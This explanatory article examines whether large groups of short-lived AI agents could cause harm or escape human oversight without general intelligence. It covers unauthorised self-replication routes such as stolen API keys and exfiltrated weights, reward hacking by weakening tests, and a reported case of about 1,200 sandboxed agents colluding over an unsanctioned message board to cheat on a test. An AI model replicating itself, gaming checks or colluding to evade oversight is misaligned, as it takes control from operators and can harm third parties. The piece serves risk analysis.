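# Whether AI agents that copy themselves into many instances to pursue a shared aim pose risks without general intelligence

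## What is the argument about AI agents that multiply?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands or sending messages, usually without a person approving each one. Companies use agents heavily to write software. One company can run thousands at once, and an agent can start other agents to help it. Each agent may run for only minutes or hours.

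Some researchers think that a large group of AI agents that copy themselves could do serious damage or escape human control, even if none of them is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that does about as well as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that the danger comes from the agents' numbers, their coordination, and their high skill in one or two areas, especially finding and exploiting software flaws. Because this argument doesn't assume a machine at least as capable as a person, as older warnings about runaway AI mostly did, it would apply earlier and to more systems if it is right.

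### How an agent works

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make an agent, a programmer connects the model to an ordinary program that runs in a loop. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes this loop in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (2026). The program sends the model a prompt containing the task, a record of what has happened so far, and a request for the next action. It then carries out the action the model returns, adds the result to the record, and repeats the process.

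Suppose a company wants an agent to translate 500 files of code from one programming language to another. The agent's first prompt contains the instruction and a list of the files. The model outputs a command to open the first file. A program runs the command, adds the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the full prompt back to the model. The model then outputs a translation, the program saves it, and the next round begins. The model itself doesn't change during this process, so the agent's only information about the task is the growing prompt and whatever it has saved to disk.

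By the fortieth file, the record is very long. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and Newport points out that a cluttered prompt can confuse the model even before the prompt reaches that limit. The usual remedy is to start a second loop with a clean record, give it ten files and the translation rules, and have it return a short summary. Fifty such loops cover the 500 files. Newport thinks "agent swarm" is too grand a name for this and prefers to call it a prompt management strategy, which seems fair for the file migration.

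Each running loop with its own record is an *instance*. When one instance starts another to do part of its task, the second is a *sub-agent*. All fifty sub-agents can use the same *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, much as fifty open documents can use the same word processor. They do not share a memory, so information from sub-agent 12 reaches sub-agent 13 only if it ends up somewhere that sub-agent 13 will read.

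When a sub-agent finishes, its working memory is lost, and only what it wrote elsewhere has any further effect. The AI company Anthropic gives a small example in its documentation for dynamic workflows, a feature of its coding agent, Claude Code. If a sub-agent stalls, the software restarts it from the same prompt. Any files the old attempt changed stay changed, but the new attempt does not get the old transcript, so it has no record of why those changes were made.

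### Why another instance costs little

Training a leading model is very expensive, but running it costs little by comparison. Once the weights are on a server, adding an instance only means adding another stream of requests. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call easy duplication a fundamental fact about software agents, one that lets a developer spread the cost of training over millions of instances. Each new instance starts with every skill the first one had, so nobody has to recruit or teach it.

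Launching instances in a batch also saves computation. They usually begin with the same text, containing the general instructions and a description of the tools, and the server can process it once and keep the result. When sub-agents in a batch share this opening text, Anthropic's software delays all but the first until it begins to answer, for up to five seconds, so that the others can reuse its work.

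An agent that is cheap to start can still be expensive to run. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (2026) describes a real job much like the example. Jarred Sumner, co-founder of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used Claude Code to port Bun from the language Zig to Rust. This produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks and cost around $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges outside customers. That is about $114 for each of Bun's 1,448 files, including review and repairs. Anthropic estimates that a million-line migration used to cost $3 to $4 million over four years. The company is describing its own product, and 19 faults turned up after the new code went in, but even if these figures considerably overstate the saving, it is still very large.

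It also costs $165,000. An operator who has a use for the code will gladly pay that. Agents working against their operator's wishes would need somebody else's computers or money for as long as they ran.

### Three ways to multiply

Writers use "swarm" and "multiply" for several quite different arrangements.

In the simplest case, an operator launches many instances. The engineer in the example starts fifty separate agents and gives each of them ten files. Some launches are far larger. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow. Instances launched this way need not have any contact with one another. The operator chooses how many there are and can shut them all down.

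The engineer can instead start one agent, which then starts fifty sub-agents with permission. According to Anthropic's documentation on sub-agents, each has its own context window, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary to the agent that started it. Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, up to a fixed depth. For bigger jobs, the model writes a short script to launch them, and Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes tens to hundreds of sub-agents in a single session. The agent decides how many sub-agents to start, but they all use the operator's account and usage limits, and the operator can see them in a list and stop them there.

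Unauthorised copying is another matter. Imagine that one of the fifty sub-agents comes across a password in a file it is translating, and uses it to start more agents on some other firm's account. Crawley and Tanaka describe several ways in which agents could add to their own numbers:

- steal API keys, the codes by which a provider recognises and bills its customers, and run more agents on them;
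- break into other people's computers and install an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download;
- copy their own weights out of the developer's servers and start them up elsewhere;
- recruit agents that are already running.

These differ a lot in how easily people can undo them. A provider can stop every agent that depends on a stolen key by cancelling the key, but there is no equivalent way to stop a set of weights on a machine whose owner has not noticed them. *Self-replication* in the strict sense is harder than most items on the list, because the agent must set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, and the copy must be able to do the same.

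Agents that copy themselves are easily confused with agents that someone else launched in large numbers. Newport at first explained the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 as ordinary sub-agents. He added a correction on 1 September, saying that OpenAI had apparently launched many hundreds of independent loops, which had started few or no helpers of their own. Those agents did coordinate, but coordination is separate from both copying and number, since two instances may work together closely and ten thousand may never exchange a message.

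In this argument, the *population* is all the instances active at one time that can contribute to the same aim. Crawley and Tanaka instead count a controlling agent and its internal sub-agents as a single unit when they act as one system. They would count the migration job's 51 instances as one unit, so a population of 1,000 in their model could mean many thousands of running instances.

### The premises

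Put in order, the argument has five premises.

1. Narrow skill is enough for some harmful acts. An agent that is very good at finding software flaws, say, can do damage with that skill even if it is poor at most other things.
2. Instances are cheap and fast. Whoever can run one agent can, given the computing power, soon run a great many.
3. Coordination lets a group do more than any member could do alone.
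4. The group's aim can depart from what its operators want.
5. Many brief instances are harder to oversee than one agent. Oversight here means people's ability to see what agents are doing, understand it, and stop or correct it.

Premise 1 is modest because it is limited to "some". The skill doesn't have to be hacking. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* describes groups of agents that infiltrate online communities and fake a consensus at very little cost. Doing this mainly takes fluent writing and many accounts.

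Having more agents helps even without coordination, so premises 2 and 3 are separate claims, though people tend to run them together. Suppose a single agent has a 2% chance of finding a way into some system. If fifty agents try separately and their attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets in. The true figure is lower because the attempts probably aren't fully independent, since instances of one model tend to miss the same things. Premise 3 is the further claim that agents working together can achieve what no number of isolated attempts would. For example, one instance finds a password and a second works out which machine it opens. How much working together helps must depend on the task. Anthropic says code migrations suit agents partly because the files are largely independent and an existing set of tests can check the results, but plenty of work, harmful or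 otherwise, has neither feature.

A *shared aim* in premise 4 is an outcome that many instances work toward. The operator may have assigned it, the model may have acquired it in training, or the instances may have agreed on it among themselves. The aim need not be malicious. If the fifty sub-agents are told to make all the tests pass, and the easiest way is to weaken the tests, then fifty instances of one model may well all find that method. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. Hammond and colleagues also warn that groups of agents could develop goals or dangerous capabilities that nobody can attribute to any single member. In the 2026 incident, according to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board to help each other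 cheat on a test.

Premise 5 looks stronger for some kinds of multiplying than for others. In the migration job, there are fifty records, the parent agent receives fifty summaries, and the engineer may read one final report. A worrying step in one record could easily go unread until long after that instance has ended, but it is still recorded. Anthropic's software shows each sub-agent's prompt and recent actions to anyone who opens the right view. Unauthorised copies on a stranger's server keep no such log for their operator, who may not know they exist.

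### Three conclusions of rising strength

People draw very different conclusions from these premises, and the premises do not support them equally.

The mildest conclusion is **serious local harm**, such as a group of agents breaking into a company or destroying its data before someone shuts the group down. This strictly requires only premise 1 (narrow skill is enough) and premise 4 (the aim departs from the operators'), because one capable agent with a bad aim could do it alone. Someone who thinks that agents coordinate badly can therefore still accept this conclusion. Cheap instances and coordination make the harm larger and bring harder targets within reach, and weak oversight gives the agents more time to cause it.

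**Lasting operation beyond oversight** is a much bigger claim. It means that the group keeps running for weeks or months, either unnoticed or in spite of people's attempts to stop it. All five premises come into play, and most of them have to hold in a stronger form than the list gives:

- The narrow skill has to include getting hold of machines and keeping them.
- Instances have to be cheap for the agents themselves, who have no company account to charge.
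- The aim has to outlast the instances that pursue it. Since each one ends within hours, it must either pass the aim on in writing or count on its successors getting the same aim from the same weights.

New instances also have to appear at least as fast as old ones run out of money, lose access or get shut down, and none of the five premises guarantees this. Unauthorised copying is essential to meeting this condition, because an operator who wants the group gone will not supply replacements.

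The physicists Crawley and Tanaka built a mathematical model of this balance of additions and losses. In their model, agents that work separately increase only if each is good enough at gaining access to new machines, but agents that collaborate can increase even if none of them is, provided there are enough of them at the start. Lasting operation therefore depends on premise 3 unless the individual agents are very capable. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory and say it is not meant to make precise predictions, so at this stage it shows how such growth could work, but not how likely it is.

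**Catastrophe**, the strongest conclusion, means harm on the scale of a whole country or beyond, such as mass deaths or a long collapse of power and payment systems. For this conclusion to follow, the "some" acts in premise 1 that a narrow skill makes possible must include catastrophic ones. Defenders, who can also run large numbers of agents, must fail to contain the damage. The most obvious way for a group of agents to cause a catastrophe is to keep operating long enough to spread. Crawley and Tanaka report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that a swarm could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets, which are networks of computers that an intruder secretly controls. A group could also do enormous harm in a single fast attack and stop operating within a day. Doubting that agents could survive for months is therefore not enough to rule out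 catastrophe, although a fast attack would have to succeed before anyone reacts.

### Where the idea comes from

Most parts of the argument predate today's AI agents. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the working of a human brain closely enough to do its job. Because an emulation is software, its owner could save it at its freshest, make a new copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour. Most people would object to being a copy that is deleted after its task. Shulman used the term *superorganism* for a group of related emulations that did not object and whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

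Deletion would also help keep the copies' values stable. A copy that lasts an afternoon has little time to change its values, so an owner could test one saved version thoroughly and then run any number of copies with the same motives. Shulman thought such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force whose members all held the same ideology. They could also form inspection teams that two hostile states would both trust to enforce a treaty. Copying spreads a sound aim as faithfully as a faulty one, which is relevant to premise 4.

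The copies closely resemble sub-agents, except that a sub-agent ends when its task does and nobody needs its consent. But Shulman's emulations could replace people in almost any cognitive task, and the main route to power in the paper depends on that. Superorganisms gain power by outcompeting everyone else for work, in an economy that might double every few weeks. A talk from January of that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the idea to intelligent software in general but kept the assumption, describing programs that could replace human labour in almost every economic niche. Agents without that ability could not take over the economy this way, but they could still run as short-lived copies with matching motives.

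In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *collective superintelligence* to a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", as the EA Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* defines it. The definition requires generality, so a thousand agents that beat every human team at breaking into networks, but do nothing else well, would not qualify.

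Bostrom's account contains much of premise 3. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises his view that a collective does best at tasks that split into parts, and that it improves with more members or better organisation. Duplication can also give the members well-aligned goals. The guide's own caveat is that ten people looking for a fact online would find it only a bit faster than one. In the comments, Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand or more between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that the easy discoveries had been made first.

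*Superintelligence 8*, a guide from the same series, describes another chapter of the book that is closer to this argument. Bostrom allows there that AI systems might have very uneven skills, and that a system could use one strong skill to gain others. Hacking is on the list of skills that would matter most to a system seeking control, since it can provide hardware, money and a way to escape human control.

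Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, grants that a vastly superior intellect would be dangerous but argues that AIs could be dangerous without one if there were enough of them. Suppose that the first AI able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run it for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. The copies could then earn money and rent more machines. In an appendix, Karnofsky considers the case in which people are cautious and run only a few such systems, and imagines a single AI hacking into enough servers to make its first copies.

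The arithmetic supports premise 2 well, and it applies to any system that takes far more compute to train than to run, even one less capable than a person. The essay gives less support for the other premises. Karnofsky explicitly sets aside why AI systems would turn on people, and asks the reader to assume that "for some weird reason" they coordinate to do so. This assumes premise 4 and much of premise 3. Premise 1 hardly arises, because each copy has the full range of human skills.

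Crawley and Tanaka drop that last assumption. Agents in their model need only be skilled at the tasks involved in adding more agents, chiefly breaking into computers, and the population can grow rapidly even if no agent's skill improves. This makes the argument relevant to present systems, but harder to make. Karnofsky could leave open how hundreds of millions of hostile workers would get past any particular obstacle, because people with general ability usually find a way around it. We can't assume the same of a group with one strong skill, so anyone making the argument has to name a harmful act and the skill it takes, then check that no step requires something the agents cannot do.

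## Can an agent be dangerous without being generally intelligent?

In one sense an agent can be dangerous without general intelligence, because computer worms have no intelligence at all and have done billions of dollars' worth of damage. A worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone's help, but it can do only what its author wrote into it.

"Without general intelligence" is harder to define when the program is an AI agent. Today's agents run on models with very broad abilities, and some people in the industry now call those models AGI. A group of agents might also be generally intelligent even if none of its members is.

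### Worms

On 25 January 2003, a 376-byte worm called SQL Slammer, about as much data as sixty words of English, spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Each infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, and any vulnerable machine that received one began doing the same. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The copies soon clogged the networks and slowed their own spread, but Slammer still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. It contained no instruction to steal or delete anything, but the traffic alone knocked out cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights.

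Slammer could spread only by exploiting one software flaw. Microsoft had released a patch for it six months earlier, so the worm could not infect machines that had the patch or ran other software. Network operators could block the particular kind of traffic it used. The worm existed only in working memory, so restarting a machine removed it, and patching the machine prevented reinfection.

NotPetya, released in June 2017, did far more damage. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used. It then spread through company networks using two flaws that Microsoft had patched in March. It also collected passwords from each infected machine and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could expose many patched ones. It scrambled the disks of the machines it infected,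 with no working way to restore them. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk alone lost about $300 million. The worm also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft, presumably by accident.

The stolen passwords let NotPetya infect patched machines, but it still followed a fixed list of methods. Researchers soon found that it looked for a file with a certain name in the Windows folder and stopped if the file was there, so creating that file protected a machine. A human intruder would have removed the check once it got in the way, but the worm couldn't detect the problem.

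The two worms are very strong evidence for premise 1 of the argument, that a narrow skill is enough for some harmful acts. They are not evidence for premise 4, because a worm cannot acquire an aim that nobody gave it.

### What an agent adds

When Slammer's packet reached a patched server, it had no effect, and the worm moved on to the next address. An agent can use the error message from a failed attempt to choose its next one. It might work out which software version the server runs, look for a different flaw, or search the machines it already controls for a password. If it is good enough at this, patching one flaw won't stop it, and the defender has to close every way in that the agent can find.

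The model that lets an agent adapt is far larger than a worm, though. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, which is more than 250 million times the size of Slammer, and it needs expensive hardware to run at a useful speed. Very few of the machines that Slammer infected could have hosted such a model. A worm could instead carry a small program that calls a model over the internet, but then it depends on an account that the provider can close. So an agent can get into places that a worm cannot, but it would spread far more slowly and to far fewer machines. Anyone who proposes a scenario with both Slammer's speed and an agent's resourcefulness needs to explain where the computing power comes from.

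Someone decided what NotPetya would do, whereas an agent given a task works out the steps for itself, and may take one its operator would have forbidden. The order in which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) expected AI risks to arrive, in *Position: Levels of AGI*, is now a poor guide to when this matters. They thought that the risks from AI below the level of an expert in most fields would probably stem more from human actions, such as misuse, than from the systems themselves. They listed misalignment as a risk of fully autonomous AI, which they thought likely to come with systems better than 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. But companies did not wait for agents to meet their demanding standard of full autonomy, which includes knowing when to consult a person, before letting them work for hours without approving each step.

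### Skill, breadth, autonomy and persistence

The word "intelligent" covers several properties that can come apart. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems on four scales:

- autonomy, meaning how far the system acts without outside direction;
- efficacy, which combines how much it can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people;
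- goal complexity;
- generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do.

They then score some real systems. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 2 for generality, since it does little except drive, and a 4 on each of the other scales. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, gets a 3 for generality but only a 2 for autonomy and a 2 for efficacy. Although the car is less general than the chatbot, it is much more capable of killing someone.

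For the argument about groups of agents, a slightly different set of four properties is more useful. *Skill* is how well the agent does one kind of task, and *breadth* is how many kinds it does well. *Autonomy* is how much it does without a person directing or approving its steps. *Persistence* is how long it keeps working toward the same outcome through failures and interruptions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat skill as part of efficacy and long plans as part of goal complexity. It helps to separate skill from persistence because an agent that can keep working for only an hour may well have the skill for a job but lack the persistence.

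Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee having the others. A pocket calculator has superhuman skill at arithmetic but no breadth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes "oracles", systems that might answer questions at a superhuman level while pursuing no goals of their own. An oracle would have skill and breadth without autonomy or persistence. The Slammer worm was fully autonomous, but it could only spread itself to other computers.

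Different harms need different amounts of each:

| Harm | Skill | Breadth | Autonomy | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding the internet with copies, as Slammer did | One ready-made exploit | None | Complete | Repeats a single action |
| Deleting a company's database by mistake during routine work | Ordinary | Little | Enough to run the command without approval | None |
| Breaking into a well-defended company | High, in finding flaws | Some, for reading documents and writing plausible messages | Optional, since a criminal could approve each step | Hours or days |
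| Operating for months while people try to stop it | High, in finding flaws and in hiding | Considerable, since it also needs money, machines and answers to new defences | Complete | Months |

Breadth matters little until the last row. This fits the three conclusions people draw from the argument, since serious local harm needs almost no breadth, while lasting operation beyond oversight needs quite a lot. Persistence differs from the other properties because a group can have it when its members do not. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that limited memory severely restricts the ability of many language models to pursue long-term goals. A group can partly overcome this weakness if each instance leaves usable notes for the next.

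Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also think that highly specialised agents are unlikely to affect many sectors of the economy, but NotPetya is evidence against this. It was a narrow program, yet it disrupted shipping, parcel delivery and the manufacture of medicines in the same week, because all those businesses ran the same operating system. A narrow program that attacks software can affect many sectors if they all use that software.

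### What counts as general

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure and how high they set the bar. Morris and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, compared nine of them before proposing their own, which rates systems on breadth and on performance relative to people who have the skill in question. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. "Expert" requires reaching the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" outperforming everyone. Below all of these is "Emerging AGI", which is broad but only as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. No level requires physical tasks. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open which tasks to test and how many a system has to pass, so their definition gives a general standard that nobody can apply exactly.

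OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues at DeepMind instead measure autonomy separately, because people can choose to give a very capable system little autonomy. An oracle, which only answers questions, could therefore meet DeepMind's definition of AGI but not OpenAI's.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition, which is an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human intelligence tests, to divide cognition into ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each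 ability is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Both score zero for storing long-term memories, because neither can learn something new and still know it days later unless someone puts it back in the prompt.

GPT-4 counts as AGI under some of these definitions and falls far short under others. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that it and its rivals were already AGI, because they could handle an open-ended range of topics and tasks. The same year, Morris and colleagues put the leading models in their lowest class of AGI, "Emerging", and said that nobody had yet achieved the "Competent" level, which best matches most other definitions. The models were even further from meeting OpenAI's standard. GPT-4 gets barely a quarter of the way to AGI on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

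An overall score is also a poor measure of danger. GPT-5 loses six points for vision and four for hearing, but an agent that breaks into servers through a text terminal would hardly need either. It gets full marks for reading, writing and mathematics. Its zero for memory is more relevant, because it limits persistence. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights hide this kind of difference, and doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. He describes long prompts and external files as ways to "fake persistence". Perhaps that is right about the kind of mind the system has, but faked persistence works just as well for attacking a network, provided the next instance reads the file.

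Tests of this kind have another gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, notes that the psychometric ones leave out autonomous agency. They also don't specify whether doing well when prompted by a person is enough. A model could in principle score 100% without ever starting anything on its own.

### Are today's agents already AGI?

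This became a public argument on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, went further than Brockman and said that AGI had arrived.

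AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and it found no generally accepted test. The closest thing to hard evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that an AI has to explore without instructions. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the AI must find out how each environment works, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

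ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, declined to draw OpenAI's conclusion. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (TNW, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). By 17 November, ARC Prize was listing a score of 100% for GPT-6.2, with the best Google and Anthropic models at 99% and 98%, which leaves the test almost no room to measure further progress. ARC Prize had warned beforehand that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so the question remains open, but the scores remove one of the better reasons for saying these models are not AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, finds that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare AI with people robustly.

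Researchers who have worked on AGI for decades disagree too. In September, Musser put the question to several of them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas still holds that "we got AGI when we started to have language", since a model that masters language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate, so he considers the first language models general but not very bright. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark.

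Goertzel's objection sets a high bar for "general", but it gives little reason to think that agents below that bar are safe. The argument about risk concerns an agent that can do only what an expert could do, but faster and in a thousand instances.

All this makes "narrow" a bad description of today's agents. A coding agent can also write a persuasive email in Portuguese, read a network diagram and explain contract law. People who call it narrow usually mean that its abilities are uneven. It might be excellent at finding software flaws, for example, but unreliable at something else that a competent adult does easily. Its abilities are uneven, but their breadth may also contribute to the danger, because breaking into a company involves a lot of incidental reading and improvising that a system that could only find flaws could not manage.

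*Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) notes that the agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 ran on a frontier model. The incident is evidence of what broad systems with strong technical skills can do, so it doesn't show that a group of truly narrow programs could have done the same. AGI was involved under Brockman's view but not under Bach's, though the facts of the break-in are the same either way. The useful claim is therefore that a group can do a given harmful thing even though its members fall short of a skilled adult at many other tasks.

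### When the group is general and its members are not

General intelligence could first appear in a group of agents even if each instance lacks it, a possibility that *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls *patchwork AGI*. The idea goes back at least to *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which Marvin Minsky proposed that human intelligence arises from many small processes, none of which is intelligent. In 2019, Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities would more likely come from many limited AI services than from one all-purpose agent.

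Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents that has to write a financial report. Agent A breaks the job up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from those filings, and agent D runs code to find trends in them. A then writes the summary. Together the four can do an analysis that none of them could do alone. With enough agents for law, chemistry, negotiation and other skills, and some way of sending each task to the agent best at it, the network as a whole may be able to do most of what people can do.

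Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to buy cheaper specialized agents, and software to direct work among them, because most jobs don't need a top model. Common communication standards let an agent find and use the skills of others. The network could become general gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for distributing the work. They think this might even happen without a central coordinator. If the agents set the goals and hire humans only for narrow jobs, such as manual work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. A physical step might therefore not stop the agents, since they could hire someone to do it.

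Tomašev and colleagues propose two conditions for recognising a group as generally intelligent. The group must routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, and it must do so across enough kinds of task to count as general. Many groups meet only the first condition. Ananthaswamy gives the example of African termites, insects a few millimetres long whose colonies build nests six or seven metres high. Termites do little besides build nests, so the colony would not count as general. The financial report example has the same limitation, since it involves only one task.

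If all four agents in the example run on the same model, B can search and D can run code only because a developer gave them different tools. A single agent with both tools might write the report perfectly well. The advantage of a group over one well-equipped agent has to be measured case by case. The patchwork idea is stronger when the agents run on different models or have access to different data.

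Copies of one model share its gaps as well as its skills, so a thousand of them have much more capacity than one but not obviously more breadth. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that copies are less likely to be at odds with one another. But the similarity that would help a group agree on an aim also limits the variety that would make it general. A group could get some of both by giving copies different tools and instructions. The clearest gap that identical copies could fill is long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. No instance stores long-term memories, but a group with shared files can accumulate what its members learn, just as a law firm keeps a record of a case after everyone who worked on it has left.

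Gharbawi reports the main objections to this idea in *The gathering swarm*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff. Independent agents may not stay aligned with one strategy or keep a common identity, and parts of the system may develop conflicting goals. Gharbawi replies that human societies cope with similar problems through norms and institutions. But those took a very long time to build, and they rely on courts and police. A group of agents would need some substitute, and Gharbawi does not offer one. Patchwork AGI remains a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that a network of clearly sub-AGI agents has become general.

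The hypothesis still exposes an ambiguity in the argument. "No AGI is involved" can mean that no instance is an AGI, or that neither the instances nor the group is. A group can be an AGI even if none of its instances is, just as an airline can fly, maintain and schedule two hundred aircraft though no single employee could. People who make the argument tend to use whichever meaning suits their point.

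If the group is not general, the argument applies to systems that already exist, but every step of the harmful act has to lie within the group's limited skills. If the group is general, that restriction mostly disappears, but the argument becomes a version of the older one about AGI, with the AGI spread over many machines. It then applies earlier than the older argument only if groups become general before single agents do, which Tomašev and colleagues think may happen. An argument that relies on worms as evidence therefore can't also assume that the group is as resourceful as an AGI.

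In practice, generality comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use six levels of generality, from a system with no application to one that can do every human cognitive task. A group of copies might be able to rent servers under a false name and answer a suspicious administrator, yet be far from able to run a business. For each conclusion about risk, one can ask how broad the group's abilities would need to be and whether they are that broad.

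Testing agents one at a time will not show whether they are dangerous as a group. A developer might test each model before release and truthfully report that it falls short of AGI by every definition. But Gharbawi warns that benchmarks for individual agents would miss abilities that appear only when the agents interact. Finding those abilities requires testing the group with the same tools, shared files and number of agents that it will have in use.

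## Can many short-lived instances do what one cannot?

Whether a group can do more than its best member depends on how the members combine their work. Short-lived instances can all try the same task, split a long task and check one another's steps, build on records left by earlier instances, or work under the direction of one instance. These methods suit different tasks, and for some tasks none of them works.

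### Trying many times

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. A 95% chance takes about 300 attempts, and a 99% chance about 460. An agent that fails 99 times out of 100 would look useless in an ordinary test, but anyone who can run it 460 times is very likely to get at least one success.

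The formula counts a success even if nobody notices it. Someone still has to pick out the one good result from the 99 bad ones, which is much harder for some tasks than others. A stolen password can be tested by trying to log in, but a group that writes a hundred business plans has no such test. Even a fairly good check may not be good enough. If about 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed and the check wrongly passes 1% of the failures, about 99 failures will pass along with the successes, so about half of the results that pass will be failures.

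Repetition also achieves nothing if p is zero, and an average success rate can hide this. Suppose an agent gets into 1% of the servers in a test. It might have a 1% chance against every server, or it might always get into one server in a hundred and never into the others. If agents make a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen server, the chance that at least one gets in is 63% in the first case and 1% in the second. Real cases are usually somewhere in between. But if the agents make one attempt on each of a hundred different servers, the chance of getting into at least one is 63% in both cases. So repetition is much more useful to an attacker who will accept any victim than to one who wants a particular company.

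A failed attempt can also raise an alarm that ends the whole campaign. If each failure has a 5% chance of doing so and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the agents get in before the alarm only about 17% of the time, no matter how many of them there are. Searching a downloaded copy of a program for flaws raises no alarm, so that part of a break-in is best suited to repeated attempts.

### Splitting a task and voting on each step

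Starting again is a poor way to complete a long task, because an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1,000</sup>) of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. For 10,000 steps, the chance is about one in 22,000.

Voting on each step helps far more. If three instances do every step separately and the majority answer is used, a step can go wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. If each instance has a 0.001 chance of error on a step and the errors are independent, the chance of that is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. The 1,000-step task then succeeds about 99.7% of the time, using three times as much computation.

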